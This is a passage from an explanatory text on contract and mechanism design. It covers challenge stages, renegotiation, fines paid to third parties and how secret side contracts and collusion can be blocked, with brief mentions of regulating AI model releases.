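Fehr and colleagues could explain the behaviour once the theory included reciprocity, a willingness to pay to punish unkind treatment. They used this explanation to design a new mechanism, which achieved high rates of truth-telling and high efficiency.

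### The simultaneous report mechanism

Three of the economists behind the work on doubts and beliefs later helped to develop a replacement. In *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) propose a class of two-stage mechanisms called *simultaneous report* mechanisms. When everyone knows the state, these mechanisms can fully implement any rule linking outcomes to states. The proof relies on initial rationalizability, which assumes less about people's reasoning than subgame perfection does. It assumes that people start out believing the others are rational, but it doesn't restrict what they believe after a surprise.

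Chen and colleagues also show that their mechanisms are robust to small amounts of incomplete information about the state. But under the earlier theorem, some small doubt can create a bad equilibrium in any finite mechanism that achieves a non-monotonic goal. The new mechanisms probably withstand only particular kinds of doubt, so a designer should check that those are the kinds present in the case at hand.

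In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, a simultaneous report mechanism did well at getting people to tell the truth, with and without complete information. The researchers report that it also outperformed several earlier mechanisms in truth-telling and efficiency, and that people were willing to use it when given the choice. This partly answers the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' doubts about such schemes, but choosing a mechanism in a laboratory is a much smaller commitment than signing a contract that contains one.

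### When a challenge stage is worth its risks

A challenge stage is most promising when only one party has something to report and the other can observe it almost perfectly. The designer also needs an offer that an honest party would refuse and a liar would accept. Such an offer is easy to find when the report is the buyer's valuation, because any price between 20 and 70 separates the two cases. It is harder to find when a developer wants to release an AI model whatever the safety tests found. It then exists only if something else, such as liability for later harm, makes release less attractive to the developer when the AI model is dangerous.

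The designer should allow challenges only to reports that someone would gain from making falsely. In the example, the seller can therefore challenge "low" but not "high". The fine should be large enough to make lying unprofitable but not much larger, since large fines let a party take revenge at little cost to itself.

Refunding the fine to a buyer who refuses the offer would make honest buyers less afraid of sellers, but it would give sellers more reason to fear dishonest buyers. In the example, lying would still be unprofitable if sellers challenged it. But a liar who refused would end up with nothing instead of losing 25, so refusing would cost him 20 instead of 45. Revenge would then cost 27 cents per dollar, which is within the range that people have been willing to pay.

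It can be hard for a court or regulator to recognise when the mechanism is failing because, unlike laboratory researchers, it does not know what each good is worth. It sees only the reports, the challenges and the responses to the offers. A buyer who accepts an offer after a challenge was probably lying, although with noisy signals he may have been honest and changed his mind. If he refuses, either the challenge was unfounded or he was retaliating, and the record looks the same in both cases. A rising number of refusals is therefore a warning sign but does not show which party is at fault.

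A record with no challenges is even less informative. The theory predicts no challenges if everyone is honest, but there would also be none if buyers always said "low" and sellers never dared to challenge them. Nobody would pay a fine in either case. To tell the two apart, the designer needs independent evidence of the truth, such as a thorough investigation of a few randomly chosen cases. In the Melbourne experiment, half the goods had the high value of 70, so a long run of "low" reports would have shown that buyers were lying.

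## Who should receive the fine if the parties can renegotiate

Under the challenge contract for the buyer and seller, a buyer who denies the investment and then refuses to pay 125 does not get the good. This deters lying only if that outcome is final. If the two can renegotiate, they will agree to a sale after all, and unless the buyer also has to pay a fine, he gets 75 instead of 60 by lying.

A high fixed price fails for the same reason. Maskin and Moore consider a contract that sets a price just below the value of the adapted good, say 149, and lets the buyer refuse to pay it. The buyer is supposed to accept only if the seller has invested. But he can refuse in either case and bargain, and he then pays 75 if the seller invested and 50 if the seller did not. They would have agreed on the same prices without a contract.

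Maskin and Moore assume that the parties can predict the result of renegotiation, that it captures all available gains, and that it leaves neither party worse off than the outcome the contract prescribed. Wasteful or unpredictable renegotiation would make the designer's job easier, because the threat of a loss would still deter the parties to some extent.

### The two-party limit

No contract between the buyer and seller alone can make the seller invest, however many messages or stages it has. To see why, suppose a contract leads each party to behave one way if the seller invested and another way if he did not. If the seller behaves as if he had invested and the buyer behaves as if the seller had not, either could be lying, so the outcome has to deter both lies.

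1. If the seller did invest, the buyer is lying. He must not save money by it, so the honest payment for an adapted good can be no more than he pays after this conflict.
2. If the seller did not invest, the seller is lying. He must not gain by it, so the honest payment for an unadapted good can be no less than he receives after this conflict.
3. Whatever the buyer pays, the seller receives. So the difference between the two honest payments can be no larger than the difference investment makes to the payment after a conflict.
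4. If the contract responds to the conflict with a sale at some price, investment makes no difference to that payment. If it responds by cancelling the sale, the two bargain, and the buyer pays 75 for an adapted good and 50 for an unadapted one, a difference of 25. If it draws lots between a sale and no sale, the difference is somewhere between 0 and 25.

Investing can therefore raise the seller's revenue by at most 25, and it costs him 30.

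Without a contract, investing already raises his revenue by 25, so a contract between the two cannot improve on having none. Evans (2006) notes in *Mechanism Design with Renegotiation and Costly Messages* that two papers found plausible circumstances in richer settings where the same is true. Che and Hausch (1999) studied investments that benefit the other party, as the seller's does here, and Segal (1999) studied trades in which only one of many possible goods turns out to be worth producing. Segal and Whinston (2002) developed a general method for working out what two parties can achieve when they can renegotiate.

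The obstacle is the lack of a suitable punishment, because no outcome leaves both parties worse off as long as all the money stays between them and neither minds risk. A designer can still find choices that the buyer would make differently in the two cases. For example, buying at a fixed price gives him all 50 of the extra value, while refusing and then bargaining gives him only 25.

### Paying an outsider

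If conflicting messages also trigger fines paid to a third party, the buyer pays more than the seller receives, and step 3 no longer holds. The limit of 25 rises by the total of the fines. The seller needs more than 30, so fines totalling more than 5 are enough.

Waiving a fine, unlike reviving a cancelled sale, helps the buyer and seller only at the recipient's expense, so the recipient has no reason to agree. Teams that share their output need an outsider for the same reason.

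Maskin and Moore use the outsider in a short contract. With the numbers of the example, it works like this:

1. The seller says whether he invested. If he says he did not, the buyer gets the good for 100.
2. If the seller says he invested, the buyer can agree and pay 150, or he can challenge. A challenge cancels the sale and costs the buyer a fine of 90, which goes to the third party. The two then bargain over the good.

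The table shows what the buyer ends up with after the seller claims to have invested.

| | Seller invested | Seller did not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer agrees | 0 | -50 |
| Buyer challenges | 75 - 90 = -15 | 50 - 90 = -40 |

The buyer therefore challenges only false claims. A seller who did not invest gets 50 if he lies and 100 if he admits that he did not invest. If he invests, he gets 150 - 30 = 120, so he invests. If he pays the buyer 60 when they sign the contract, each ends up with 60. Any fine between 75 and 100 would work.

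Unlike the disagreement fine, this contract has no false consensus, because the buyer loses less by challenging a lie than by going along with it. But if the seller has invested, a spiteful buyer can give up 15 to make the seller lose 75.

The buyer and seller might also try to avoid the fine by settling before it falls due. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) expect parties to write a new contract rather than hand money to an outsider, which can ruin a mechanism that relies on such fines. In the contract above, if the seller lies and the two settle just before the buyer challenges, they save 90. Splitting it equally leaves the seller with 50 + 45 = 95, which is only 5 less than the 100 he would have had by being honest, so the contract still works. If he could get 60 of the 90, he would end up with 110 and do better by lying.

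Economists have also proposed several ways of managing without an outside recipient for the fine, or of preventing renegotiation altogether.

| Remedy | What deters the parties | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Random payments between the parties | A gamble they dislike | They are averse to risk and cannot cancel or insure the gamble |
| Rewards for evidence of renegotiation | Fear that the other will inform | Courts enforce the reward and can recognise a new deal |
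| Financial claims held by strangers | A large payout if the terms change | The parties don't know how many claims exist |
| Costly messages | Expenses that no later deal can recover | Messages have an unavoidable cost, and the parties think many rounds ahead |
| A private coin toss | Offering new terms may make the old ones more expensive | The person who gets the offer can report it secretly |

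### Lotteries for risk-averse parties

If two people both dislike risk, a large gamble can hurt both of them even when all the money stays between them. Suppose each would pay about 1 to avoid a coin toss in which the loser pays the winner 20, and their dislike of risk does not depend on their wealth. Each would then pay about 87 to avoid the same toss for 200. The toss for 200 could therefore replace the fine of 90 in Maskin and Moore's contract. The buyer would still challenge only false claims, and a seller who lied would also suffer from the gamble.

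The toss has to follow the challenge immediately, because both parties would like to call it off before the coin lands. Once it has landed, the winner won't give the money back. Maskin and Moore disagree about whether such a toss is practicable. Moore's side is in Hart and Moore (1999), *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, which defends the theory of incomplete contracts against criticisms by Maskin and Tirole. According to Evans, the main doubt is whether anything can stop the parties from renegotiating before the toss.

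Maskin and Tirole reply that this matters less than it seems. In their version, a party whose challenge fails pays the other a random fine. A party with a valid challenge does not expect it to fail, so he has no reason to bargain over the fine. A party with a false challenge will want to settle to avoid the random fine, but the threat of it weakens his bargaining position. If the random fine is bad enough, he is still worse off after settling than if he had never challenged.

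Another objection, which Maskin and Tirole attribute to Oliver Hart, is that a party could insure himself against the gamble with someone who does not mind risk, which would remove the punishment. They answer that the parties could keep the details of the randomising device secret. This defence is weak, because a party who wants insurance has an incentive to show the insurer how the device works.

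### Rewards for evidence of renegotiation

Maskin and Tirole also question why rational people would leave themselves free to renegotiate. The parties could register their contract publicly and carry it out in front of an arbitrator. Or they could include a clause saying that if either party produces evidence of a second contract, that contract becomes unenforceable and the other party owes them a large penalty.

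Suppose the penalty is 200 and the contract has cancelled the sale of a good worth 150. A new agreement would give each party 75. But once they sign, either party can do better by taking the agreement to court and collecting 200, so neither wants to sign.

Hart pointed out that the seller could get around this by selling to a middleman, who then sells to the buyer. Each sale is a first contract, so a ban on second contracts does not cover it. Maskin and Tirole suggest extending the ban to equivalent deals with third parties, or banning such deals only after someone has departed from the expected behaviour, so that the ban does not block legitimate trade. The parties could also exchange the good for cash and write nothing down. The ban then works only if someone can prove that the exchange took place.

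Courts may be a bigger obstacle. *Mediated Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2025) reports that courts generally refuse to enforce clauses that forbid renegotiation. In a 1919 New York case, Justice Cardozo wrote that "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." Courts might also refuse to enforce a reward for exposing a new contract, since it has much the same purpose as a ban. Maskin and Tirole accept that renegotiation is common in practice, but object that theories which assume perfectly rational parties do not explain it.

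### Financial claims that pay out if the terms change

Boukouras (2014), in *Renegotiation-Blocking Through Financial Claims*, proposes giving outsiders a financial stake in keeping the original terms. Before they sign, the parties issue certificates that each entitle the holder to a large payment if the contract changes. In the example, one certificate paying more than 150 would cost the parties more than they could gain by reviving a cancelled sale.

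This fails if the parties know how many certificates there are. Suppose there are exactly 50. The parties offer 0.01 for each and renegotiate only if they get all of them. A holder who refuses to sell prevents the renegotiation and keeps a worthless certificate, so everyone sells.

Boukouras therefore has the parties print a large number of certificates, destroy a random handful without counting them, and hand out the rest to strangers in a marketplace. No matter how many they later buy back, they can't be sure they have them all, and a single missing one would cost them more than they could gain.

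The parties might instead try to keep the new deal secret. But if one broke it, the other would have to sue, and if court hearings are public, the certificate holders would find out. Each party can therefore break a secret deal without fear of being sued. This argument is weaker for an immediate exchange of goods for cash, which doesn't need a court to enforce it.

The certificates would also penalise harmless changes, such as a later delivery date. If they work, the threat to cancel the sale becomes real, so an honest misunderstanding could waste a good worth 150. A fine would only move money to someone else.

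### Costly messages

Renegotiation cannot recover time or effort that the parties have already spent. In *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences*, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992) give the example of a seller who must spend 1.2 before anyone knows whether the buyer will value the good at 1 or 2, which are equally likely. Charging 0.9 when the value is 1 and 1.7 when it is 2 would bring the seller 1.3 on average and leave the buyer a gain in either case. But Rubinstein and Wolinsky show that a contract can only set a constant price if it must never lead to an inefficient outcome, even after a lie. To cover the investment, that price would have to be at least 1.2, which is more than the low-value buyer will pay.

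If renegotiation takes time and the parties lose from delay, a contract can achieve any price rule that stays between the two parties' valuations and never falls when either valuation rises.

Evans gets a stronger result from the cost of sending a message, which can be as small as the cost of a phone call. Applied to the buyer and seller, his mechanism would work roughly like this:

1. The seller says whether he invested. If the buyer does not object, they trade at 90 or 50.
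2. If the seller says he invested, the buyer can object and name a price between 50 and 75, say 60. The seller must then pay him 200.
3. The seller can either sell at 60 or send a message asking for a delay, which he can do up to 1,000 times. Each message costs him 1, and the buyer refunds 0.99 of it.
4. After 1,000 delays, the contract prescribes no sale, and the two bargain.

A seller who lied can expect only 50 from bargaining, so he accepts 60 at once and has lost 200 by lying. A seller who told the truth can expect 75, so he would keep asking for delays, almost entirely at the buyer's expense. The two would settle immediately to avoid wasting 1,000 on messages, but the buyer would be in a weak position. If they split the savings equally, the buyer would end up 490 worse off than if they had bargained only over the good. That is far more than the 200 he received, so he objects only to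 false claims.

Evans proves that mechanisms of this kind can achieve almost any efficient rule, however small the cost of a message. But the smaller this cost, the more rounds the mechanism needs, and both parties have to work out what would happen in the last round. In the Melbourne experiment, many buyers misjudged their partners in a game with only three stages, so a contract with 1,000 stages seems unlikely to work as intended.

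### Mediated renegotiation

Attar and colleagues study a different problem, *moral hazard*, in which an employer cannot observe whether a worker makes an effort. The employer is indifferent to risk and the worker dislikes it. A court can check the result of the work, so the worker's pay can depend on it.

In their numerical example, the worker's satisfaction is the square root of her pay, minus 2 if she makes an effort. She accepts the job only if her satisfaction will average at least 10. Effort raises the chance of a good result from 25% to 75%. The cheapest contract that gets her to make the effort pays 169 for a good result and 81 for a bad one. Her satisfaction then averages 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 9 - 2 = 10 with effort and 10 without it, so she is just willing to make the effort.

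This contract is the *second best*, the best the employer can do without observing effort, and it costs him 147 on average. Once the worker has made the effort, but before the result is known, both would prefer a fixed wage of 145, which costs him less and spares her the risk. But a worker who expects a fixed wage has no reason to make an effort. Fudenberg and Tirole showed in 1990 that when the employer can make such an offer, there is no equilibrium in which the worker is certain to make the effort.

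Attar and colleagues add a mediator, which can be a computer program:

1. If the employer offers new terms, the worker can report this privately to the mediator before she answers him.
2. The mediator then tosses a coin and tells only her the result. If she wins, her existing contract improves to 225 for a good result and 121 for a bad one. If she loses, it worsens to 121 and 49.
3. She accepts or rejects the employer's offer. If she rejects it, the changed contract applies.

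Once she has made the effort, her expected satisfaction is 12 from the improved contract and 8 from the worsened one. The employer's offer of 145 is worth about 10 to her. She therefore accepts it if she lost the toss and rejects it if she won. Her average is then about 11, which is more than she would get by not reporting the offer.

The employer pays 145 if she lost, but if she won he is stuck with a contract that costs him 199 on average. Her acceptance is bad news for him because she accepts only when the old contract has become cheap. No other fixed wage does better for him than making no offer:

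| Fixed wage offered | When the worker accepts | Employer's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 147 |
| Just over 100 | Only if she lost the toss | About 149.5 |
| 145 | Only if she lost the toss | 172 |
| Just over 196 | Always | About 196 |

So he makes no offer, and the toss never happens. The penalty for proposing new terms goes to the worker, so no outsider receives a fine. In this version she is indifferent about whether to make the effort and whether to report honestly. Attar and colleagues show that slightly different payments remove this indifference, and prove that the second best is then the only equilibrium outcome.

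The mechanism allows renegotiation, so it avoids the legal objection to banning it. It only requires a pause before the worker accepts new terms. Attar and colleagues argue that the law of duress supports the pause, because that law protects people's ability to seek advice before they sign.

They also show how to replace the mediator with a smart contract, a program that runs on a public blockchain and makes payments automatically. Everything the program sends is public, so it cannot send the worker the result of the toss privately. Instead, she chooses one of three messages: no offer, better terms on heads, or better terms on tails. She posts her message encoded, so that nobody can read it without a random number only she knows. The program then tosses the coin publicly, but the employer can't tell which side she picked. Later she publishes the number, and the program checks her message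 and pays her. If she does not publish it, the program treats her as having accepted the new terms and pays nothing.

This version still needs the threat of punishment by a court to keep the employer from misreporting the result of the work to the program. The parties could also defeat the program by emptying the accounts it pays from. Locking up enough money in advance would prevent this, but it would be expensive. In the sample code, the toss depends on whether the timestamp is odd or even when the employer reports the result. A real version would need a toss that he cannot influence by choosing when to report.

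The code also fails to keep the worker's message secret if she chooses to reveal it. The employer could offer 145 on condition that she show him her number and so prove that she reported no offer. If she had asked for the toss, she could not meet this condition and would get an average of 10, slightly less than the offer is worth. So she would report no offer and accept. Attar and colleagues show that an offer of this kind defeats the mechanism if the message is public. A secure version would therefore need a message whose content the worker cannot prove to anyone.

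The mechanism would not solve the buyer and seller's problem, because the worker's pay depends on a result that a court can check, while the seller's reward has to depend on an investment that a court can't check. Attar and colleagues expect their approach to extend to other cases of renegotiation, including some in which nobody is averse to risk. But their main example of such a case is a supplier who alone knows its costs, whereas the buyer and seller here both know whether the investment took place.

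### Choosing the recipient

A fine paid to an outsider is the simplest option for the buyer and seller. It works even if they are indifferent to risk, and it needs only two steps. The outsider needs a right to the money that starts when the parties sign and that they cannot cancel without the outsider's consent. To secure this right, the buyer could deposit the 90 with a bank at the start and get it back if no fine falls due.

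A charity with no other ties to either party would be a reasonable recipient. A regulator that can waive fines would be a worse one, because the parties might expect it to waive them. But even a charity gains from any fine, which gives it a motive to make a secret deal with one of the parties.

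## Preventing secret deals with the third party

Suppose a charity collects the disagreement fines and makes a secret deal with the buyer. The seller has invested and truthfully says so. The buyer denies it, so each pays 20 and the charity receives 40. If the charity returns 30 to the buyer, he ends up with 70 instead of the 60 he would get by being honest. The charity keeps 10, and the seller drops from 60 to 40.

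Any kickback between 20 and 40 leaves both colluders better off. Their joint gain is 20, the amount of the seller's fine, because the kickback returns the buyer's own fine to him. Larger fines make such deals more tempting, since a fine of 200 on each party would give the colluders 200 to share. The seller could make the same kind of deal against the buyer by denying his own investment.

Moore and Hart raised the problem of secret deals in a 1988 footnote. According to Baliga and Sjöström, Moore and Hart put no limits on what such a deal could enforce, so the buyer and the third party could act as if they had merged. Payments between the two would cancel out, and they would receive whatever the seller lost. The limit on two-party contracts would then apply again, and the seller would not invest.

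In a 1985 draft of the same paper, Moore and Hart considered a contract that penalises the buyer for failing to send a message. If the penalty goes to the seller, he will claim that the message never arrived. They noted that paying the penalty to a third party would remove this temptation, but they excluded third parties from their analysis because they thought such contracts might be difficult to carry out.

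### The symmetry assumption

The objection gives the buyer and the charity a power that the buyer and seller lack. If two people could merge their interests by contract, the buyer and seller could do so themselves and would have no hold-up problem. Baliga and Sjöström therefore assume that every group has access to the same kind of contract. In their formal model, events unfold as follows:

1. The third party can offer a secret side contract to either the buyer or the seller, who accepts or refuses it. The other party does not find out.
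2. The buyer and seller invest, and each sees what the other does. Both also see how luck affects the results.
3. Under the original contract, they report to a judge, who prescribes a trade, or no trade, and payments among the three.
4. If there is a side contract, the two colluders report to a second judge, who orders payments between them.
5. The buyer and seller can secretly renegotiate the trade. One of them, picked at random, makes a final offer.

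Both judges are incorruptible, and either could be a private arbitrator or a computer program. Giving the colluders an honest judge is generous, since they would probably find it harder to get one. The judges differ in what they can verify:

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the seller invested | No | No |
| The trade that the original contract prescribes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports and payments under the original contract | Yes | No |
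| Reports and payments under the side contract | No | Yes |
| Later renegotiation | No | No |

The argument requires that the second judge cannot see the original reports and payments. Colluders need secrecy, because a judge who could see their deal could punish them for it. If they can meet in secret, then under the symmetry assumption the original parties can too. Moore and Hart had suggested that even a public side contract could escape punishment if it was too complicated for outsiders to recognise as collusion. Baliga and Sjöström reply that the original hearings could then be just as hard for outsiders to understand.

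They also explain how payments could stay secret. One person gives cash to the judge, who passes it on without a receipt. A bank statement would show that someone withdrew the money but not where it went. If the judge is a program, it could open a new account in the recipient's name, so the recipient could not prove that he had not been paid.

The colluders have two advantages over the original parties. They can punish each other by destroying money, while the original contract can only transfer it. They also face no risk that one of them will make a further secret deal with somebody else. The result would still hold without these advantages.

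### Why the contract prescribes no trade

Judges can hide messages and cash, but not the delivery of a good. Suppose the original contract required a sale when the reports matched and cancelled it when they differed. The side contract could then require the buyer to pay the charity 100 if the sale went ahead, and the charity to pay the buyer 30 if it was cancelled. The second judge could enforce this without knowing what anyone had reported.

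Baliga and Sjöström's *secret message mechanism* is a version of the disagreement fine without this leak. It prescribes no trade regardless of what is reported, so the second judge always sees the same thing. Even if the price the buyer and seller later negotiate became known, it would show only whether the seller had invested, not what the buyer had reported.

A regulator who decides whether a developer may release an AI model can't prevent secret deals this way, because the decision has to depend on the reports and everyone can see what was decided. The developer could promise to pay the evaluator if the model was released, and a judge could verify the release.

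### Why the kickback cannot depend on the lie

If the charity pays the buyer 30 before he reports, he can keep the 30 and tell the truth, which saves him the fine of 20. If the charity promises to pay afterwards, it can wait until the buyer has lied and then keep all 40. The buyer and the charity need a side contract to enforce the promise, and the second judge has to ask them what happened.

Suppose their side contract has these payments:

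| Answers to the second judge | Buyer | Charity |
|---|---|---|
| Both say the buyer contradicted the seller | 30 | -30 |
| Both say he did not | 0 | 0 |
| Their answers differ | -50 | -50 |

If both always answer truthfully, the deal works. The buyer lies to the first judge, admits the lie to the second and collects his 30. But if each expects the other to say there was no contradiction, each does best to say the same, even after the buyer has lied. The buyer then loses 20 and gets nothing back. This is the same false consensus problem as under the disagreement fine, except that here it hurts the colluders.

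Baliga and Sjöström's Theorem 1 extends this to every possible side contract. They prove that suitable fines give the mechanism a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* in which nobody offers a side contract, both parties report honestly, and the outcome is the first best. In such an equilibrium, each party's plan is the best choice at every point, given what that party believes about the things it can't see, and these beliefs must fit what it has seen. In outline, the proof for a deal between the buyer and the charity goes like this:

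1. Suppose the buyer accepts a side contract. The seller does not know about it, so he invests and reports honestly as before.
2. By the time the colluders face the second judge, nothing they say can change the payments under the original contract. Each simply wants as much as possible from the side contract, whether or not the buyer lied.
3. Any pair of answers that is an equilibrium after a lie is therefore also an equilibrium after the truth. So there is an equilibrium in which the colluders give the same answers in both cases, and the answers reveal nothing.
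4. The buyer then receives the same side payment whatever he reports. Contradicting the seller would cost him 20 and bring him nothing, so he tells the truth.
5. With honest reports there are no fines to share. A fixed payment between the buyer and the charity can't make both better off, so at least one of them has no reason to make the deal.

The same argument applies to a deal with the seller. The charity knows whether the buyer lied, since it sees the reports and receives the fines, but it can't be bound to admit what it knows.

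More elaborate side contracts don't help the colluders. A side contract would upset the honest equilibrium only if all its own equilibria were good for both colluders. To ensure this, the second judge would have to find two outcomes that one of the colluders ranks differently after a lie than after the truth, but no such outcomes exist. Baliga and Sjöström point out that the same obstacle arises under stricter definitions of equilibrium.

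The deal would be even weaker if the colluders couldn't destroy money. Whatever the buyer gained from the side contract, the charity would lose, and every equilibrium of such a game gives the same average payment. The kickback would therefore be the same after a lie as after the truth. To punish conflicting answers, the colluders would need a fourth party to receive their fines, and one of them could then make a secret deal with that party.

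A preliminary version of *Contracting with Third Parties* used whistle-blowing clauses to prevent collusion, but the published proof for the buyer and seller does not need them.

### The integer game

Theorem 1 shows that an honest equilibrium exists, but the false consensus between the buyer and seller is also an equilibrium. Baliga and Sjöström's Theorem 2 removes every bad equilibrium by adding an *integer game* at the start, before anyone can offer a side contract.

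The buyer and seller each secretly name a whole number, which can be zero. If both name zero, the secret message mechanism goes ahead. If either names a positive number, there are no reports or fines, and whoever named the higher number immediately wins a payment from the other. The payment equals what the winner would get in the honest equilibrium minus what he would get without a contract. In the example, this is 60 - 50 = 10 for either party. The seller then does not invest, so the winner ends up with 60 and the loser with 40.

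Each party can therefore be sure of 60 by naming a higher number than the other. No equilibrium can give either of them less, because he would name a higher number instead. Together they can't get more than 120, because that is the most they can produce and the third party never adds money. So every equilibrium must give them exactly 60 each, which is possible only if the seller invests. Naming zero and then reporting honestly is such an equilibrium, because neither party could get more than 60 by starting a contest over numbers.

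For example, a buyer who expects a false consensus that would leave him with 35 names a positive number and gets 60 instead. This also protects against collusion. If an equilibrium involved a deal between the buyer and the charity, the seller would expect it and name a high number. The seller must predict the deal correctly, but he needs no evidence of it.

A weak point of the theorem is that it doesn't predict what the parties would actually do if both expected to deny the investment whatever the seller did. With that expectation, the seller would not invest, and the payoffs would be 55 for him and 45 for the buyer. Each would prefer 60, so each would try to name the higher number, and either could always beat the other's choice. Because this contest never settles, the expectation can't be part of an equilibrium.

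The numbers must also have no upper limit. Suppose the form has room for only three digits and the buyer wins ties. If both write 999, the seller can't win by changing his number, and the buyer would lose 20 by lowering his. This is an equilibrium in which the seller does not invest and ends up with 40, which is worse than having no contract.

### Collusion without enforceable payments

Baliga and Brusco (2000), in *Collusion, renegotiation and implementation*, avoid integer games but restrict collusion in a different way. In their model, any group can agree on what its members will report, but nobody can enforce a payment that depends on a report. They justify this by supposing that the mechanism's designer also controls the courts, which can refuse to enforce contracts that interfere with honest reporting. Colluders can still make promises, but only ones they would want to keep after the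 reports are in.

This assumption is enough to protect the honest equilibrium under the disagreement fine. A buyer who contradicts the seller loses 20, and the charity has no reason to refund him. But the false consensus also remains an equilibrium, because the party who benefits from it would refuse to join the other in switching to the truth.

Baliga and Brusco therefore use a mechanism with several stages, which resembles a challenge. A group has a fixed stock of goods to divide, and everybody except possibly one outsider knows the state. The mechanism works roughly like this:

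1. The informed people name the state in turn. If they all agree, the goods are divided as the designer wants for that state.
2. If someone contradicts the first speaker, another informed person chooses between two options that he would rank differently in the two states they named. Baliga and Brusco call this person the test agent.
3. If the choice supports the challenger, he very probably receives all the goods. If it supports the first speaker, the outsider very probably receives them.

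With three or more informed people, a challenger and a test agent could take turns supporting each other's false challenges. To prevent this, Baliga and Brusco let the first speaker decide, in most cases, who receives the goods. He has a small chance of winning everything if his decision fits the test agent's choice, so he follows what he expects an honest test agent to choose.

Honest reporting is provably the only equilibrium, even if any group can change its plans together at any stage, provided that at least two of the informed people rank some pair of options differently in any two states, after allowing for renegotiation. The number of stages and choices is finite, so the result does not rely on an endless contest to name the highest number. The outsider does not need to know or report anything and serves only as a "money dump", receiving the goods that the others lose when they disagree.

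Baliga and Brusco also show that this kind of collusion makes no difference when there are only two people, and that the limits in that case come from renegotiation alone. Renegotiation always leads the two to an outcome they can't both improve on, so they have nothing to gain by coordinating their reports.

However, they acknowledge that the task becomes much harder if people can tie later payments to their reports. Someone could start a false dispute so that the outsider received everything, and the outsider could return most of it. This is Moore and Hart's objection again, and Baliga and Brusco avoid it by assumption. The three positions compare as follows:

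| | What colluders can enforce | Whether fines to a third party can work |
|---|---|---|
| Moore and Hart | Any deal, as if they had merged | No |
| Baliga and Brusco | No payment that depends on a report | Yes, if preferences differ enough between states |
| Baliga and Sjöström | Payments that depend on visible trades and on what the colluders tell their own judge | Yes, if the original reports stay secret |

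### Ways around the secrecy

A secret deal becomes enforceable if the buyer can prove to the second judge what he reported. A signed receipt or a recording of the hearing would be enough. In *Third-Party Budget Breakers and Side Contracting in Team Production*, Bull (2009) thinks that side contracts can depend on the original messages in most practical settings. He shows that when they can, a third party is useless in the team problem he studies.

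The buyer could also avoid proving anything by selling control of his report. If he reports through a website, the charity could pay him 30 in advance for his password and submit the denial itself. The buyer would have 70 and the charity 10, as in the original deal, and neither would need to trust the other to pay later. To prevent this, the first judge would have to hear each party in person and alone, or let the buyer secretly replace any report submitted in his name. Elections use private voting booths for a similar reason.

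Secrecy can make some kinds of abuse harder, but it can also make others easier. Buffa, Liu and White (2024), in *Privacy and Team Incentives*, study organisations in which only the people who sign a contract can see it. An employer can then secretly weaken one worker's incentives at the expense of the others who depend on that worker's effort.

A different problem arises if people's attitude to risk depends on their wealth. A buyer who has paid a fine of 20 is poorer and may refuse a gamble he would otherwise have taken. The second judge could offer him the gamble to learn something about whether he had paid the fine, so the kickback could depend on the lie after all. Baliga and Sjöström answer that if colluders can use lotteries, so can the buyer and seller, and Maskin and Moore showed that they then don't need a third party. If lotteries are impractical, as Hart and Moore argued in 1999,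 they are impractical for colluders too.

This answer removes the problem only if the designer chooses the right contract. A designer who assumed that lotteries were impractical and relied on the disagreement fine would still be vulnerable to collusion if the colluders found a way to use lotteries.

The past could also matter if the colluders dislike lying. The proof assumes that the charity cares only about money when it faces the second judge. If the charity dislikes lying even slightly, it has a reason to answer differently after a lie than after the truth. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden used such preferences to remove the bad equilibria of an ordinary mechanism, and a well-designed side contract might use them in the same way to help the colluders cheat the seller.

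Baliga and Sjöström assume that both parties know the state and can pay large fines, and they describe these assumptions as strong. They recommend applying any limits on wealth or information to side contracts too, but they leave open when collusion would matter under those limits.

### Friends and repeat partners

Baliga and Sjöström's honest equilibrium depends on the buyer expecting that, if he accepted a secret deal, the charity would deny the lie and he would go along with the denial. He therefore refuses the deal. This expected behaviour is consistent, but in the example the side contract also has an equilibrium in which both tell their judge the truth, and it leaves both of them better off than having no deal.

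The buyer doesn't need to be certain of being paid. With a kickback of 30, he gains 10 if the charity admits the lie and loses 20 if both deny it, so he should accept if he thinks the chance of payment is above two thirds. If the charity offers nearly all of the 40, a chance slightly above one half is enough.

Strangers may not trust each other this much. Once the buyer has lied, the charity gains 30 if both deny the lie, and it could insist that it will deny it whatever the buyer says. But the colluders chose each other and can discuss their answers beforehand. If the third party is the buyer's brother or an old friend, the two seem much more likely to answer their own judge truthfully than to both deny the lie. In that case, the seller can take little reassurance from Theorem 1, and Theorem 2 protects him only if he foresees the deal.

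People who expect to deal with each other again may not need a side contract. Suppose a large buyer uses the same standard contract and the same charity with hundreds of suppliers. Each time he contradicts an honest supplier, the charity gives him 30 of the 40 it receives and keeps 10. If it kept the whole 40, it would gain 30 once, but the buyer would never collude with it again. The charity is therefore better off paying him each time if the chance of another deal is always above 75%. With a kickback only just above 20, this threshold falls to about 50%.

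Keeping the original reports secret doesn't prevent such an arrangement, and neither do the rules of evidence, because no judge has to enforce it. Baliga and Brusco rely on courts refusing to enforce bribes, but that doesn't stop friends who keep their word anyway. The symmetry assumption covers what people can enforce by contract, not how much they trust each other. The buyer and seller may trust each other less than two friends do, and if they trusted each other as much, they might not need the contract.

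The choice of recipient can make these informal deals harder. The contract should exclude anyone with family, business or other lasting ties to either party, and the same recipient should not serve one buyer repeatedly. The first judge could also draw the recipient at random from a long list after the parties have reported. A buyer who contradicts the seller then loses 20 for certain and can get back at most 40, and only if the recipient drawn has made a secret deal with him. He would need such deals with more than half the list to expect a profit.

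Another precaution is to pool the fines from many contracts and pay them out once a year. Recipients would see only the total, so they could not tell which buyer to reward for triggering a fine. A buyer who tried to claim his kickback would have to persuade a recipient that he had lied, but he would have no more evidence than a buyer who had told the truth.

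## Fines based on joint output, and what secret deals can depend on

Some fines don't require reports. If a court can measure what a group produces, a contract can require everyone to pay a fine when output falls short, whoever was to blame. But if the colluders and a judge who enforces their secret deal can also measure output, that deal can depend on it too.

### The team problem

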